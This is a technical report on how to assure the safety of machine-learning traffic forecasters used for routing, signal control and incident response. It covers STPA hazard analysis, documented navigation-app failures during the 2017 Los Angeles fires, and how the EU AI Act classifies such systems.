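# Safety assurance of machine-learning traffic prediction: robustness requirements and operational risk

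## What a traffic forecaster does and what its assurance must show

Traffic prediction estimates speeds, flows and travel times on a road network minutes or hours ahead. Navigation services use it to choose routes and estimate arrival times. Road authorities use it, or plan to, to divert traffic, time signals and place patrols. A control centre that relies only on live measurements can detect a queue only after it has formed. *Short-Term Traffic Prediction for Proactive Transportation Management*, from the US National Operations Center of Excellence (NOCoE), describes using historical and current data to forecast traffic in real time, perhaps 10 to 60 minutes ahead, so that agencies have time to delay or prevent a breakdown in flow.

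A *forecaster* is a learned model that predicts the traffic state some minutes ahead from recent measurements. The *traffic state* is the speed, flow and occupancy of each road section at a given time. *Assurance* is the work of showing that a particular use of a forecaster is safe enough. It usually produces an *assurance case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

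### From detectors to a traffic state

A detector is a fixed roadside or in-road sensor that measures passing traffic. A common type is the inductive loop, a coil of wire under the road surface whose inductance changes when a vehicle passes over it. Roadside equipment counts those changes to get flow (vehicles per unit of time) and times them to get occupancy (the share of time a vehicle covers the loop). Two loops a few metres apart measure speed from the time a vehicle takes to travel between them. With a single loop, speed can only be estimated, using an assumed average vehicle length.

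Probe data are positions and speeds reported by phones or vehicles moving in traffic. Software matches each position to a road section and averages the speeds reported there. Probe data cover roads that have no detectors, but only some vehicles report, so speed is much easier to estimate from them than flow. On a quiet road at night, the average may come from one or two phones.

The centre then aligns all of this data to the same time steps, typically five minutes long. Research datasets have the same form. *GAS-PFN* (2026), a paper on forecasting for road networks that a model has not seen before, uses six standard datasets with between 170 and 883 sensors each. They include METR-LA (speeds from 207 highway sensors in Los Angeles County) and PEMS-BAY (325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area). Two of the six, PEMS04 and PEMS08, record speed, flow and occupancy, which is why *A Sparsity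 Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) uses them. All six come from California and the newest dates from 2018, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model will perform well on a different road network today.

These datasets commonly use zero to mark a missing reading, and *GAS-PFN* follows standard practice in excluding zero-valued targets from both training and scoring. This also excludes true zeros, such as the flow just beyond a crash that has closed the road.

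### How the forecaster turns one hour into the next

*From GPU to Microcontroller* (2026) states the usual task: predict the next hour at every sensor, as 12 steps of five minutes. The input is commonly the preceding hour in the same form. For 300 detectors and one quantity, say speed, the forecaster takes in 3,600 numbers and produces 3,600. In the notation of Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, with both windows set to 12 steps:

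X̂(t+1 … t+12) = f( X(t−11 … t) ; G )

X contains the measurements, X̂ contains the predictions, and f is the learned model. G is a graph showing which detectors the road network connects. Each detector is a node, and each road link between two detectors is an edge, often with a weight that decreases with road distance.

The dominant type of forecaster in research is the spatiotemporal graph neural network. It works roughly as follows:

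1. For each detector and each past time step, the network converts the reading into a short list of numbers, its internal representation.
2. It mixes each detector's numbers with a weighted sum of its neighbours' numbers. One round brings in information from adjacent detectors; after *k* rounds, information has travelled *k* links.
3. It mixes each detector's numbers across the time steps, so that a speed that has been falling for 20 minutes produces a different result from one that has just dropped.
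4. It repeats the mixing over roads and over time in several layers.
5. A final layer converts the result into 12 predicted values for every detector.

Developers train the network on months of past records. They compare its predictions with what followed and adjust the weights to shrink the difference.

The graph helps because congestion moves along roads. A jam holds back the traffic that would have gone downstream, and its queue grows upstream, so some models pass information both with and against the direction of travel. Bahi points out that readings at non-adjacent sensors can also move together, so other models learn extra links from the data. These links matter for assurance because they spread bad readings as well as early warning of a queue. Where the model has learned its own links, a fault at one detector can disturb forecasts for a road several miles away.

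Researchers disagree about how much the graph adds. Bahi reports that a well-built historical average, which returns the typical value for that time and weekday, is surprisingly hard to beat. *From GPU to Microcontroller* fits a separate ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients) for each sensor, small enough to run on a microcontroller with 520 KB of memory. A model that uses only one sensor's data cannot anticipate a queue coming from the next junction, but faults in neighbouring sensors cannot affect it. An agency should have a reason for choosing the larger model, and a small gain in average accuracy may not be enough.

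### Mean absolute error

The standard score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the difference between predicted and measured values:

MAE = ( |e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ| ) / n

Each e is one prediction minus the matching measurement. Suppose a forecaster predicts 59, 57 and 50 mph at three detectors, and the detectors measure 60, 55 and 35 mph. The absolute errors are 1, 2 and 15 mph. Their mean, the MAE, is 6 mph.

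A forecast that is wrong by 6 mph at all three detectors has the same MAE as the original one, although the original missed a serious slowdown and this one missed nothing important. The mean squared error, which squares each difference before averaging, is about 77 for the original forecast and 36 for this one. Many papers report both measures. Error also tends to grow with the forecast horizon and depends on how the scoring treats missing readings, so an MAE means little unless both are known.

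### Three uses and three levels of authority

A forecast affects traffic only when someone or something acts on it. The main uses here are routing, signal control and incident response, and the forecaster's authority can vary in each.

| Use | Informs an operator | Recommends an action | Acts automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | A screen shows predicted travel times on two roads | Software proposes a diversion message for approval | The roadside sign changes without approval |
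| Signal control | A screen shows predicted queues at junctions | Software proposes a different signal plan | The controller switches plan |
| Incident response | A map marks sections where the forecaster predicts a sharp slowdown | Software proposes where to station a patrol | The dispatch system sends the patrol |

The lower two levels correspond to what *Predictive Analytics for Traffic Management Systems* (Shah, Pecheux and colleagues, 2024) calls decision support tools. These tools process data for operators or suggest actions to them. Some also simulate a proposed action first, so that the agency can see its likely effect on travel times.

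An operator's approval is a safeguard only if the operator has the time and information to refuse. NOCoE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations* records a 2025 meeting of 28 US agencies at which Kyle Nelson of Michigan's transportation department warned against staff rubber-stamping generative AI output after a cursory review. The same concern applies to traffic forecasts. If an operator accepts every proposed diversion within five seconds, the system is in effect automatic, even if the procedure manual describes it as advisory.

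### How far road agencies use prediction

Navigation services already run learned forecasts at scale. Road agencies have gone less far, and the available evidence about them is American and easy to misread because it mixes surveys of interest with lists of deployments. AASHTO, the association of US state highway departments, received 76 responses to its survey on AI in operations. *AASHTO Survey Reviews Impact of AI on Operations*, in AASHTO Journal, reports that 77.3% named traffic management and optimisation as a critical area for AI, and 76% named data quality and availability as a challenge. Neither figure measures how many systems are in use.

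Working systems do exist. Egge, Tate and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role and Use Within State DOTs*, catalogue more than 60 uses of AI, and several in traffic operations involve prediction:

- Pittsburgh and Quincy, Massachusetts, run Surtrac, which detects vehicles approaching a junction, predicts the queues and adjusts the green times. This is automatic action on a prediction, though one that looks ahead by about a signal cycle rather than an hour.
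- Missouri runs a $2 million system on the I-270 motorway in St. Louis that, as USDOT (the US Department of Transportation) describes it, predicts the likelihood of crashes from traffic volumes, weather and special events. Its outputs feed ramp signals and message signs. Missouri's own list of risks includes false alarms and missed detections.
- Tennessee runs a decision support system on the I-24 corridor near Nashville that covers diversion routes, signal timing and ramp signals. Preliminary results show about 9% fewer crashes with injuries or deaths, but they do not separate the effect of prediction from that of the new lane and speed controls.

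Other deployed forecasts differ more from five-minute traffic-state prediction. Washington State predicts truck-parking space up to six hours ahead at 13 sites, with about 88% accuracy. Tennessee also forecasts where serious crashes are likely, and supervisors use the forecasts to plan weekly patrols, according to USDOT's *Next Generation Transportation Management Centers and Transportation Management Systems* (2025).

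Pennsylvania's queue-warning signs, described in the same briefing, work automatically without a forecast. When measured probe speeds fall below 30 mph, software posts a preset message upstream. Crashes on the equipped corridors fell from 1,808 a year to 1,625. Anyone proposing a forecaster for a similar job has to show why it is worth using instead of a simple rule like this one.

Network-wide speed and travel-time forecasting is mostly still in trials. Texas field-tested learned travel-time models on corridors in Austin and El Paso, and USDOT's *Texas Study Showed Machine Learning-Based Travel Time Predictions Were 40 Percent More* (2025) reports that they were 40 percent more accurate than traditional methods at peak periods. Iowa's system detects incidents, but its developers are still training it to predict them. *AI Applications for Transportation Operations and Asset Management* (2026),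 a guide from ITS America, an industry and agency association, describes models for route optimisation and incident detection as "still in early deployment". The guide's closest example of automatic routing on a forecast is a Houston system that uses rainfall, water levels and predictive algorithms to steer vehicles away from flood-prone roads, but the guide gives no error rates for it.

Several agencies have also ruled out the highest level of authority, at least for now. Texas requires that humans make the final decisions, and North Carolina has no plans for fully autonomous technology. Anyone assuring a system that diverts traffic automatically based on a learned forecast will therefore find few precedents. They may also lack access to the model, since Egge and colleagues found that most state agencies buy AI from vendors, often under procurement rules written for other goods.

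### An illustrative control centre

The later calculations use an imaginary control centre, and all of its figures are illustrative. It has 300 detectors, about as many as PEMS04. One five-mile motorway section has five detectors a mile apart and takes 5 minutes to drive at 60 mph. An alternative road between the same two points takes 6 minutes. The centre uses its forecasts for the diversion signs before the motorway section, the choice of signal plan on the alternative road, and the dispatch of incident patrols. It has not yet decided how much authority to give the forecaster in each use.

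The two routes tie when the motorway also takes 6 minutes, an average speed of 50 mph. The predicted speed at a single detector can produce that tie. If four of the one-mile stretches run at 60 mph and the forecaster predicts 30 mph on the fifth, the predicted time is 4 × 1 minute + 2 minutes = 6 minutes.

### Four ways the inputs can go wrong

Suppose traffic at the centre's third motorway detector is really moving at 35 mph.

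*Random noise* makes the detector read 33 mph in one interval and 36 in the next. The errors have no consistent direction, so they partly cancel when the forecaster combines many readings.

A *sensor fault* occurs when a detector stops reporting, reads consistently high, or sticks at one value, such as 60 mph all afternoon. These errors persist, so averaging over time does not remove them. One power failure can also disable a whole row of detectors at once.

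*Distribution shift* is a difference between the traffic a model was trained on and the traffic it is used to forecast. For example, a detector correctly reads 35 mph after a crash has closed two lanes, but a forecaster trained on ordinary rush hours predicts that traffic will recover as usual. Bahi notes that models forecast traffic poorly during incidents, storms, closures and large gatherings because these are rare in the training data. Shift can also be gradual, as road works, new developments and changing travel habits alter traffic patterns.

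*Deliberate falsification* differs from the rest in that a person chooses the error. False data injection falsifies the live measurements a model receives, and data poisoning falsifies its training data, though some routing papers also use "data poisoning" for false live data. An attacker can pick the detector and the moment at which a plausible value does most damage, so tests with randomly failed sensors are a poor guide to this threat. ITS America warns that intruders could reach traffic data streams, and agencies raised "false data" as one of their concerns at the 2025 meeting.

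### Accuracy, robustness and safety

Accuracy is how close predictions come to measurements under stated conditions, usually on a held-out part of the same dataset. Robustness is how well that accuracy holds up under a stated disturbance of a stated size. A more accurate model can be less robust. In *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, the model with the best accuracy on complete data degraded most when readings were missing. Robustness to one disturbance also doesn't imply robustness to another. A forecaster that stays accurate when detectors stop reporting may still fail in a snowstorm, even with every detector working.

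Safety concerns the risk of injury from the whole system of forecaster, signs, signals, operators and drivers. At the illustrative centre, a false prediction of 30 mph at one detector where traffic will do 60 adds only 0.1 mph to the MAE over 300 detectors (30 ÷ 300), but it is enough to make the two routes look equally fast. An operator who sees the prediction on a screen can check a camera and ignore it, but if the prediction changes the sign directly, drivers start to leave a clear motorway. A perfectly accurate forecast can also contribute to harm, for instance when the diversion it triggers overloads junctions on the other road.

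The assurance therefore has to cover a specific use and level of authority. It must state which disturbances the forecaster will face and how large they can be, and show that the risk to road users stays acceptable under those disturbances.

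## Tracing how a wrong forecast can cause harm

A hazard analysis starts from the harm and works backwards to its possible causes. If it started from the model instead, with an entry such as "prediction error too large", it could not distinguish an error that sends drivers towards a wildfire from one that nobody on the road would notice.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works backwards in this way. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen without any part breaking. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The vibration produced a touchdown signal while the craft was still in the air, so the computer disabled the thruster and the lander crashed. Disabling the thruster would have been correct on the ground. A traffic forecast can cause similar harm by giving a working sign or a competent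 operator false information about the road. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a USDOT white paper, names STPA as one of several methods for finding the hazards of AI in transport.

### The four steps of STPA

*STPA Handbook* divides STPA into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and explain how each could occur.

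**Losses and hazards.** A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The illustrative centre chooses three: death or injury on or beside the road, damage to vehicles or property, and long delays. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. "Detector 3 sticks" is therefore a possible cause and not a hazard, because it describes one component. A wildfire isn't a hazard in this sense either, since the centre has no control over it, but sending drivers towards the wildfire is. Thomas advises keeping the list short, at no more than about seven to ten. The centre has five:

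- *Misdirection*: the centre sends drivers onto a road that is closed, dangerous or unsuited to the traffic.
- *Hidden queue*: standing traffic reaches a place where fast traffic does not expect it.
- *Blocked emergency vehicle*: an ambulance, fire engine or patrol cannot get through.
- *Exposed stopped vehicle*: a vehicle stands in a live lane with no warning or protection.
- *Conflicting greens*: signals give right of way to two crossing movements at once.

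The **control structure** is a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. Each controller has a way of choosing actions and a *process model*, which is its current representation of what it controls. For a human controller, these are a procedure and a mental model. Thomas includes predictions in the process model, which is where a forecaster enters the analysis. If the forecast only informs an operator, the operator is the controller and can check the forecast against cameras and experience. If the sign changes automatically, the sign software is the controller, and the forecast may be its entire process model.

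The centre's control actions are posting diversion messages, choosing signal plans and dispatching patrols. Its feedback comes from detectors, probe data, cameras and phone calls. An arrow from the sign to the drivers does not mean that drivers obey. Drawing the diagram can expose missing feedback. For example, if the alternative road has detectors only at its two ends, the centre could divert hundreds of vehicles onto it without seeing a queue form in the middle.

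**Unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Thomas gives four ways this can happen, and for the diversion message they are:

1. The centre does not post the message although the motorway is closed ahead.
2. It posts the message while the motorway is clear and the alternative road is already full.
3. It posts the message too late, after drivers have passed the last exit.
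4. It leaves the message up too long, after the motorway has reopened.

Thomas calls the four categories "provably complete", but this applies only to the types of action, so an analyst could still miss a context. He also insists that the context be the true state of the road, not what the controller believes it to be. For example, "posts a diversion while the motorway is clear" is correct, but "posts a diversion when the forecaster wrongly predicts 30 mph" mixes the action with one of its causes and would leave out the case where an operator chose the wrong message from a menu.

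**Loss scenarios.** The last step asks why a controller would take the unsafe action. Thomas lists four ways a process model can come to be wrong, and each has a counterpart in traffic forecasting:

- *The information is wrong.* A detector sticks at one value. Vasudevan, Townsend and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS)*, warn that sensor malfunctions can cause incorrect predictions if the system has not been trained on them.
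- *The information is right but the controller misreads it.* Distribution shift has this effect, as when a forecaster expects the usual rush-hour recovery after a crash.
- *The information arrives late or not at all.* Thomas singles out systems that assume a default value when feedback is missing. If software fills gaps with the normal free-flowing speed, a closed road with no reports looks like the fastest one on the map.
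- *The information does not exist in the system.* No data feed carries the boundary of an evacuation zone.

An attacker could cause several of these scenarios on purpose, so the analyst checks each one for that possibility. Two other kinds of scenario can occur even when the forecast is correct. The rule for choosing an action may be poor, as when software diverts traffic without checking how much the other road can carry. Or something may go wrong after the controller sends a command, such as a sign failing to clear or an intruder changing the sign's message.

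### The centre's hazard table

The table applies the method to the illustrative centre. Its last column names protections that do not depend on the forecast.

| Use | Unsafe control action | How the forecast could cause it | Hazard | Independent protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Posts a diversion while the motorway is clear | One detector sticks at a low speed | Misdirection; hidden queue | Operator checks a camera |
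| Routing | Sends drivers towards a closure or fire | An emptying road looks fast | Misdirection | Roadblock; closure list that overrides the forecast |
| Signal control | Gives a busy motorway exit too little green | Forecast of exit traffic is too low | Hidden queue | Queue detector on the exit that forces a longer green |
| Signal control | Holds a plan that fills a junction on an ambulance's route | Forecast of cross traffic is too low | Blocked emergency vehicle | Signal priority for the ambulance, if the queue has room to move |
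| Incident response | Sends a patrol late or not at all | Forecast shows normal traffic around a stopped vehicle | Exposed stopped vehicle | Phone calls; camera checks |
| Incident response | Operator dismisses a true alert | Earlier alerts were mostly false | Exposed stopped vehicle | Second source, such as a camera, shown with the alert |
| Signal control | Shows green to crossing movements | None, if the forecast only selects among stored plans | Conflicting greens | Malfunction monitor in the signal cabinet |

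A row stays in the table even if its last column lists a protection, and each protection needs its own evidence. Thomas rules out deleting the row because STPA is a worst-case method and the protection may fail or may not suit the situation.

The table does not rank the rows. Yu and colleagues use the common definition of risk as probability multiplied by severity, but concede that the probability is hard to calculate for AI because many failures come from inputs that nobody considered in training. An analyst can judge severity from the table but will often have to give the probability as a range.

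### Routing: onto the wrong road

All figures here are illustrative. In the first case, the centre's third motorway detector is stuck at 20 mph while traffic passes it at 60 mph. The forecaster predicts 20 mph for that mile and 60 mph for the other four, so the predicted time is 3 + 4 = 7 minutes. The alternative road takes 6 minutes, so the sign changes.

Suppose the motorway carries 4,000 vehicles an hour and one driver in five follows the sign. That puts 800 vehicles an hour onto a road that already carries 700 and can carry 1,200, so 300 an hour have to queue. After half an hour the queue holds 150 vehicles and, at 25 feet each, is about 0.7 miles long. It blocks side turnings, and some drivers leave it for narrower or steeper residential streets.

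This happens only if the forecasting model accepts a reading that neighbouring readings contradict, nobody checks a camera, enough drivers comply, and the other road lacks room for them. The centre can prevent this at any of these points, but improving the model addresses only the first.

A misleading forecast of high speed is harder to catch. When police close a road ahead of a fire, the few phones still reporting belong to people on their way out, who may be moving freely. A forecast of 40 mph on that road may be right, in which case its MAE would show no error. But nobody should be on the road, and improving the forecast's accuracy would not help because the traffic state does not include that fact. The centre needs a list of closures that overrides the forecast, and someone to keep the list current.

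### Signal control: a queue with nowhere to go

A *timing plan* sets the length of a signal's cycle, how the cycle is divided between movements, and when it starts relative to the next junction. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Control Systems Handbook* describes controllers that store several plans and switch between them on a daily schedule or by remote command. Control centre staff can already change the plan for a crash or roadworks, as Mid-America Regional Council's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023) explains. A forecasting system would choose the plan earlier, based on predicted traffic.

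Suppose the centre manages a motorway exit that joins the alternative road at a signal. The exit is a single lane 1,000 feet long, so it holds 40 vehicles. The forecaster predicts light exit traffic, and the software picks a signal plan that lets 8 vehicles a minute through, but 12 arrive. The queue grows by 4 vehicles a minute and fills the exit in 10 minutes, which is only two of the centre's five-minute forecast updates, and then vehicles start queuing on the motorway itself.

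The centre's own diversion sign could start this by sending extra vehicles to the exit. A forecaster trained on ordinary exit flows will not predict them, so a correct routing decision could make the signal forecast wrong.

The same problem can delay an ambulance. Many signals can turn green for an approaching emergency vehicle, but that does not help if the cars in front have nowhere to go. A signal plan that lets a queue block a junction can make this priority system ineffective even when every signal works correctly.

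### Incident response: late help and ignored alerts

A car breaks down at night in a live lane of the illustrative motorway, midway between two detectors. Traffic is light, at 20 vehicles a minute, and drivers steer around the car. Speeds at the detectors hardly change, so the forecaster predicts an hour of normal traffic. A passing driver phones to report the car ten minutes later, after 200 vehicles have passed it at speed.

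Although the forecaster did not cause the car to stop, it may have delayed the car's detection, depending on how the centre monitored the roads before it had a forecaster. If operators used to cycle through the cameras every few minutes and now watch a map of predicted slowdowns, they detect stopped cars more slowly. An assurance case should compare the new arrangement with the old one, because the map is least useful on quiet roads, where a stopped car causes little slowdown.

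False alarms can cause harm by leading operators to ignore alerts. The centre has 300 detectors and a new forecast every five minutes, so the forecaster has 86,400 chances a day to raise an alert. If it raises a false one only once in 10,000 chances, operators see about nine false alerts a day. If three real incidents also occur and the forecaster catches two, only two of the day's eleven alerts are real. An operator who checks every alert for a month learns that checking usually wastes time, and may start to dismiss alerts unread. Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but causes the forecaster to miss more real incidents, so a centre has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid missing incidents. Missouri's list of risks for its I-270 crash-prediction system includes both false alarms and missed incidents.

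### What the signal cabinet already prevents

US signal cabinets contain a device, called a *malfunction management unit* or conflict monitor, that exists to stop every light from turning green at once, which people new to the subject often fear a faulty AI system will cause. The device is separate from the controller that times the lights. If it detects conflicting signals, it overrides the controller and switches the junction to flashing red, which US drivers must treat as a stop sign.

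According to the Federal Highway Administration's handbook, the monitor can also detect out-of-range voltages, loss of the signal that shows the controller is working, and clearance intervals (the yellow and all-red time between one green and the next) that are too short or missing. Modern controllers can then report the fault to the centre. *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, a chapter of the US manual on traffic control devices, requires both the monitor and an independent flasher. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* specifies that a malfunction flash should be red in all directions, with no flashing yellow for the main road.

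This limits what a forecast can do. If a forecaster can only choose among stored plans, its worst error produces greens that are too long, too short or badly timed for the traffic. It cannot produce two conflicting greens unless the stored plan or the controller is also faulty, and then the monitor should intervene. The handbook describes checks that an agency *can* configure, so the assurance case should confirm the settings in each cabinet. If software sends newly calculated timings instead of selecting a tested plan, the argument needs to be reassessed.

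The monitor also has no information about queues, so a plan that backs traffic onto a motorway passes all its checks. The flashing safe state reduces a junction's capacity, so at a busy junction it may cause the hidden queue that the centre wants to avoid.

Other protections act later in the chain, such as cameras, roadblocks, queue-warning signs and drivers' own observations. They are independent only if the fault that corrupts the forecast does not affect them. Yu and colleagues warn about common-mode errors, in which a single fault defeats several layers of protection at once. For example, if a forecast relies on a stuck detector, an alarm that checks the forecast against the same detector's readings will find no discrepancy.

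### From queues and delay to injury

Since conflicting greens are largely guarded against, a wrong forecast would lead to injury mainly through queueing, delay or misdirection. These routes are less direct than a collision between vehicles that both have a green light, which may be why Yu and colleagues place traffic prediction for vehicle navigation in a "functional" role, below the safety-critical one. They define that role as tasks unrelated to safety, yet the hazards they list for it include outcomes that lead to unsafe conditions, such as a stranded vehicle. The label fits an arrival time shown on a phone, but it fits less well when a forecast determines how much green time a motorway exit gets. How the law classifies such a use is a separate question.

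The end of a queue is dangerous because approaching drivers may not see it in time to stop. At 60 mph, or 88 feet a second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 300 feet to stop on a dry road and perhaps 430 on a wet one. If the queue from the exit ends just past a bend or the crest of a hill, drivers may not see it until they are closer than that. A collision with the queue is a *secondary crash*, meaning one that happens at the scene of an earlier incident or in the queue behind it.

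Crashes fell by about 10% on Pennsylvania corridors equipped with queue-warning signs. If warning drivers about queues prevents crashes, then creating queues without warning probably causes some. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes on those roads, and the totals include all crashes, not only those at the ends of queues. The result is some field evidence that unexpected queues cause crashes, but it does not give the centre a rate of injuries per mile of queue for its risk estimate.

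There is less evidence on emergency response. In KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017), residents near a Los Angeles motorway complain that the navigation app Waze has for years sent heavy traffic along their narrow canyon roads. KPCC adds that such roads hamper emergency response even in good conditions, but gives no response times. A centre can get better evidence from its own records by comparing ambulance journey times along the alternative road on days with and without a diversion.

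### Failures on record

The best-documented case of misdirection comes from the Los Angeles fires of December 2017. The Skirball Fire shut the 405 motorway on 6 December, and drivers looked for other routes. KPCC cites officials who said that apps had routed some drivers into neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders. City councilman Paul Koretz made the same charge in a motion, reported in *Waze, Google Maps make traffic matters worse during Skirball and Creek fires*, and added that the apps had caused congestion there.

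The police were more cautious. Their spokesperson, Rosario Herrera, told Jalopnik (*LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*) that she knew of no specific driver whom an app had led to a fire, and that the warning was preventive. Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) reports that the police were not alleging a systematic fault.

The firmest evidence is a USA Today reporter's first-hand account in KREM's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017). Waze offered the reporter a route to the Getty Center museum through the Bel Air district, with no sign of a closure or a fire. A police officer, acting independently of the app, was turning cars away at the entrance because the road led to the fire. CBS News' *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires* (2017) confirms that police had posted officers at key junctions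 for this purpose.

The most likely cause is slow and incomplete closure data. City staff told KPCC that a closure report passed through several checks, starting with officers on the ground, before it reached Waze. Waze said that it would normally mark such streets as off limits within an hour or two. It later closed about 110 road segments, and according to Jalopnik, the city's transport department had identified only 13 of them. KPCC suggests that the routing software may have favoured empty streets because no one had sent it the evacuation boundary. That matches the false impression of speed described above, but it is conjecture because neither company published its speed estimates or routing records for that morning. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, includes USA Today's 2017 story under the title "Waze Navigates Motorists into Wildfires". The entry describes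 what happened fairly, but it should not count as a known failure of a learned forecaster.

Inside Science reports that Waze, Google Maps and Apple Maps gave inaccurate drive times for days during a run of storms near Santa Cruz, California. According to the article, some showed the normal time of about an hour for a mountain crossing and failed to report blocked roads, and commuters were stranded or delayed. Missing closure data again looks like the underlying fault, though a travel-time model that detected the lack of traffic might have flagged its estimate as doubtful.

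Only one of these cases involves crashes. Segarra (2018), in *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes*, reports that residents of one of the steepest streets in Los Angeles blamed apps for sending drivers there who then crashed. This is an allegation, not the finding of an investigation. Even if the residents are right, the forecast may have been accurate, since the street could well have been quicker than the main road. The fault would then be that the app gave too little weight to the gradient when choosing the route.

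None of these accounts links an injury to a machine-learning forecaster, but that is weak reassurance. They are all news reports about navigation apps rather than an agency's own signs or signals, and people who write crash reports have no reason to record which prediction put a driver on a particular street. To establish the link, an investigator would need the forecast, its inputs and the message or route that followed. A road authority controls all three for its own systems and can store them from the first day of operation, so that investigators can later check a crash on the alternative road against what the sign showed and why.

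## Deciding which laws and standards apply

A diversion sign creates the same hazards in the European Union and the United States, but its operators have different legal duties. In the European Union, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets detailed requirements for a forecasting system if it counts as *high-risk* and very few if it does not. In the United States, a federal rule sets accuracy and availability levels for the traffic information that states report, whether or not a machine-learning model produced it. Neither sets a maximum error for traffic forecasts.

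### Classifying a forecaster under the EU AI Act

Most of the Act's duties fall on the *provider*, who develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer*, who uses the system, has fewer duties. A road authority that builds and uses its own forecaster is both provider and deployer.

The classification takes five steps:

1. Confirm that the software is an AI system, meaning one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions. A learned forecaster qualifies. A rule written entirely by people, such as Pennsylvania's 30 mph threshold for queue warnings, does not.
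2. Find the use in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems meant to serve as safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or utilities (water, gas, heating and electricity).
3. Decide whether the forecaster is a *safety component*.
4. Check whether the operator is a *critical entity*.
5. See whether one of the exceptions in Article 6(3) applies.

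The third step is the hardest, and the law on it changed in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers them. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety (Article 6(1b)).

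A forecaster bought to shorten journeys therefore looks exempt under Article 6(1a) because of its purpose, but the effects of its failure may bring it into scope. At the illustrative centre, a wrong forecast of light exit traffic can let a queue grow back onto the motorway within ten minutes. The hazard table gives the evidence for arguing the failure route.

Whether a product falls within scope because of its purpose depends on how the provider describes it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the definition of intended purpose, which is based on the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales materials. If the provider promises fewer crashes in a brochure, the product could come into scope even if the manual describes it as a tool for reducing delay.

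The Commission's draft guidelines interpret point 2 as applying only if the operator is designated a critical entity under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains. The same forecaster could then be high-risk at a national motorway operator and unregulated in a city without the designation, although a queue on a fast road is equally dangerous in both. Operators need not tell suppliers whether they are designated and can instead require high-risk compliance in the procurement documents.

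Article 6(3) exempts some systems that fall within an Annex III use but pose no significant risk. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists the four conditions, of which a provider needs to meet one:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns or deviations in decision-making without replacing or influencing the human assessment.
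- It performs a task preparatory to an assessment covered by Annex III.

A system that profiles individuals cannot qualify for any exemption. Averaging probe data by road section is not profiling, but predicting where a particular driver will go might be.

A forecast would probably not count as merely preparatory just because other software chooses the signal plan. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) assess a combination of AI systems as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision. McCann FitzGerald also expects the exceptions to high-risk classification to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects people or equipment does more than a narrow or preparatory task.

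An authority can also become a provider without intending to. Suppose the centre buys a forecasting platform that its vendor sells as an information tool, then connects it to the signal controllers. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The July amendments require the original vendor to share documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the system must not become high-risk. An authority should check for that clause before signing the contract.

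### Where the Commission's draft draws the line

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) says that regulators will start from them and that a provider who departs from them needs to document its reasons. The guidelines are not law, and the general-principles volume, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

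Under the draft's interpretation, a safety component of infrastructure must directly protect physical integrity. McCann FitzGerald lists six functions that would qualify, including detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm and limiting possible harm. Tools that only inform, organise or optimise would not qualify.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of worked examples, applies this to road traffic. An AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly is high-risk, as is a control system that communicates with road users and gives some of them priority at junctions. A platform that analyses real-time data to optimise flow is not high-risk, provided it does not directly trigger changes in traffic management that may affect safety.

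The Commission's second reason for leaving out the platform, that traffic systems can function without it, is weak. The same page puts software that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges in scope, though it describes that software as an *additional* safety component, comparable to an emergency button and not needed to run the bridge. Since a system that isn't needed for operation can be in or out of scope, the more useful test for a forecasting system is whether its output changes signs, signals or dispatch without a separate decision.

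### The centre's three uses

The table applies the draft to the illustrative centre. It assumes that the centre is in the EU and is a critical entity.

| Use of the forecast | Closest comparison | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Operator sees predicted queues and chooses a signal plan | Flow-optimisation platform | Not high-risk on the draft's reading |
| Software switches the signal plan | AI that adjusts traffic lights | High-risk |
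| Operator sees predicted travel times and decides on a diversion | Flow-optimisation platform | Not high-risk on the draft's reading |
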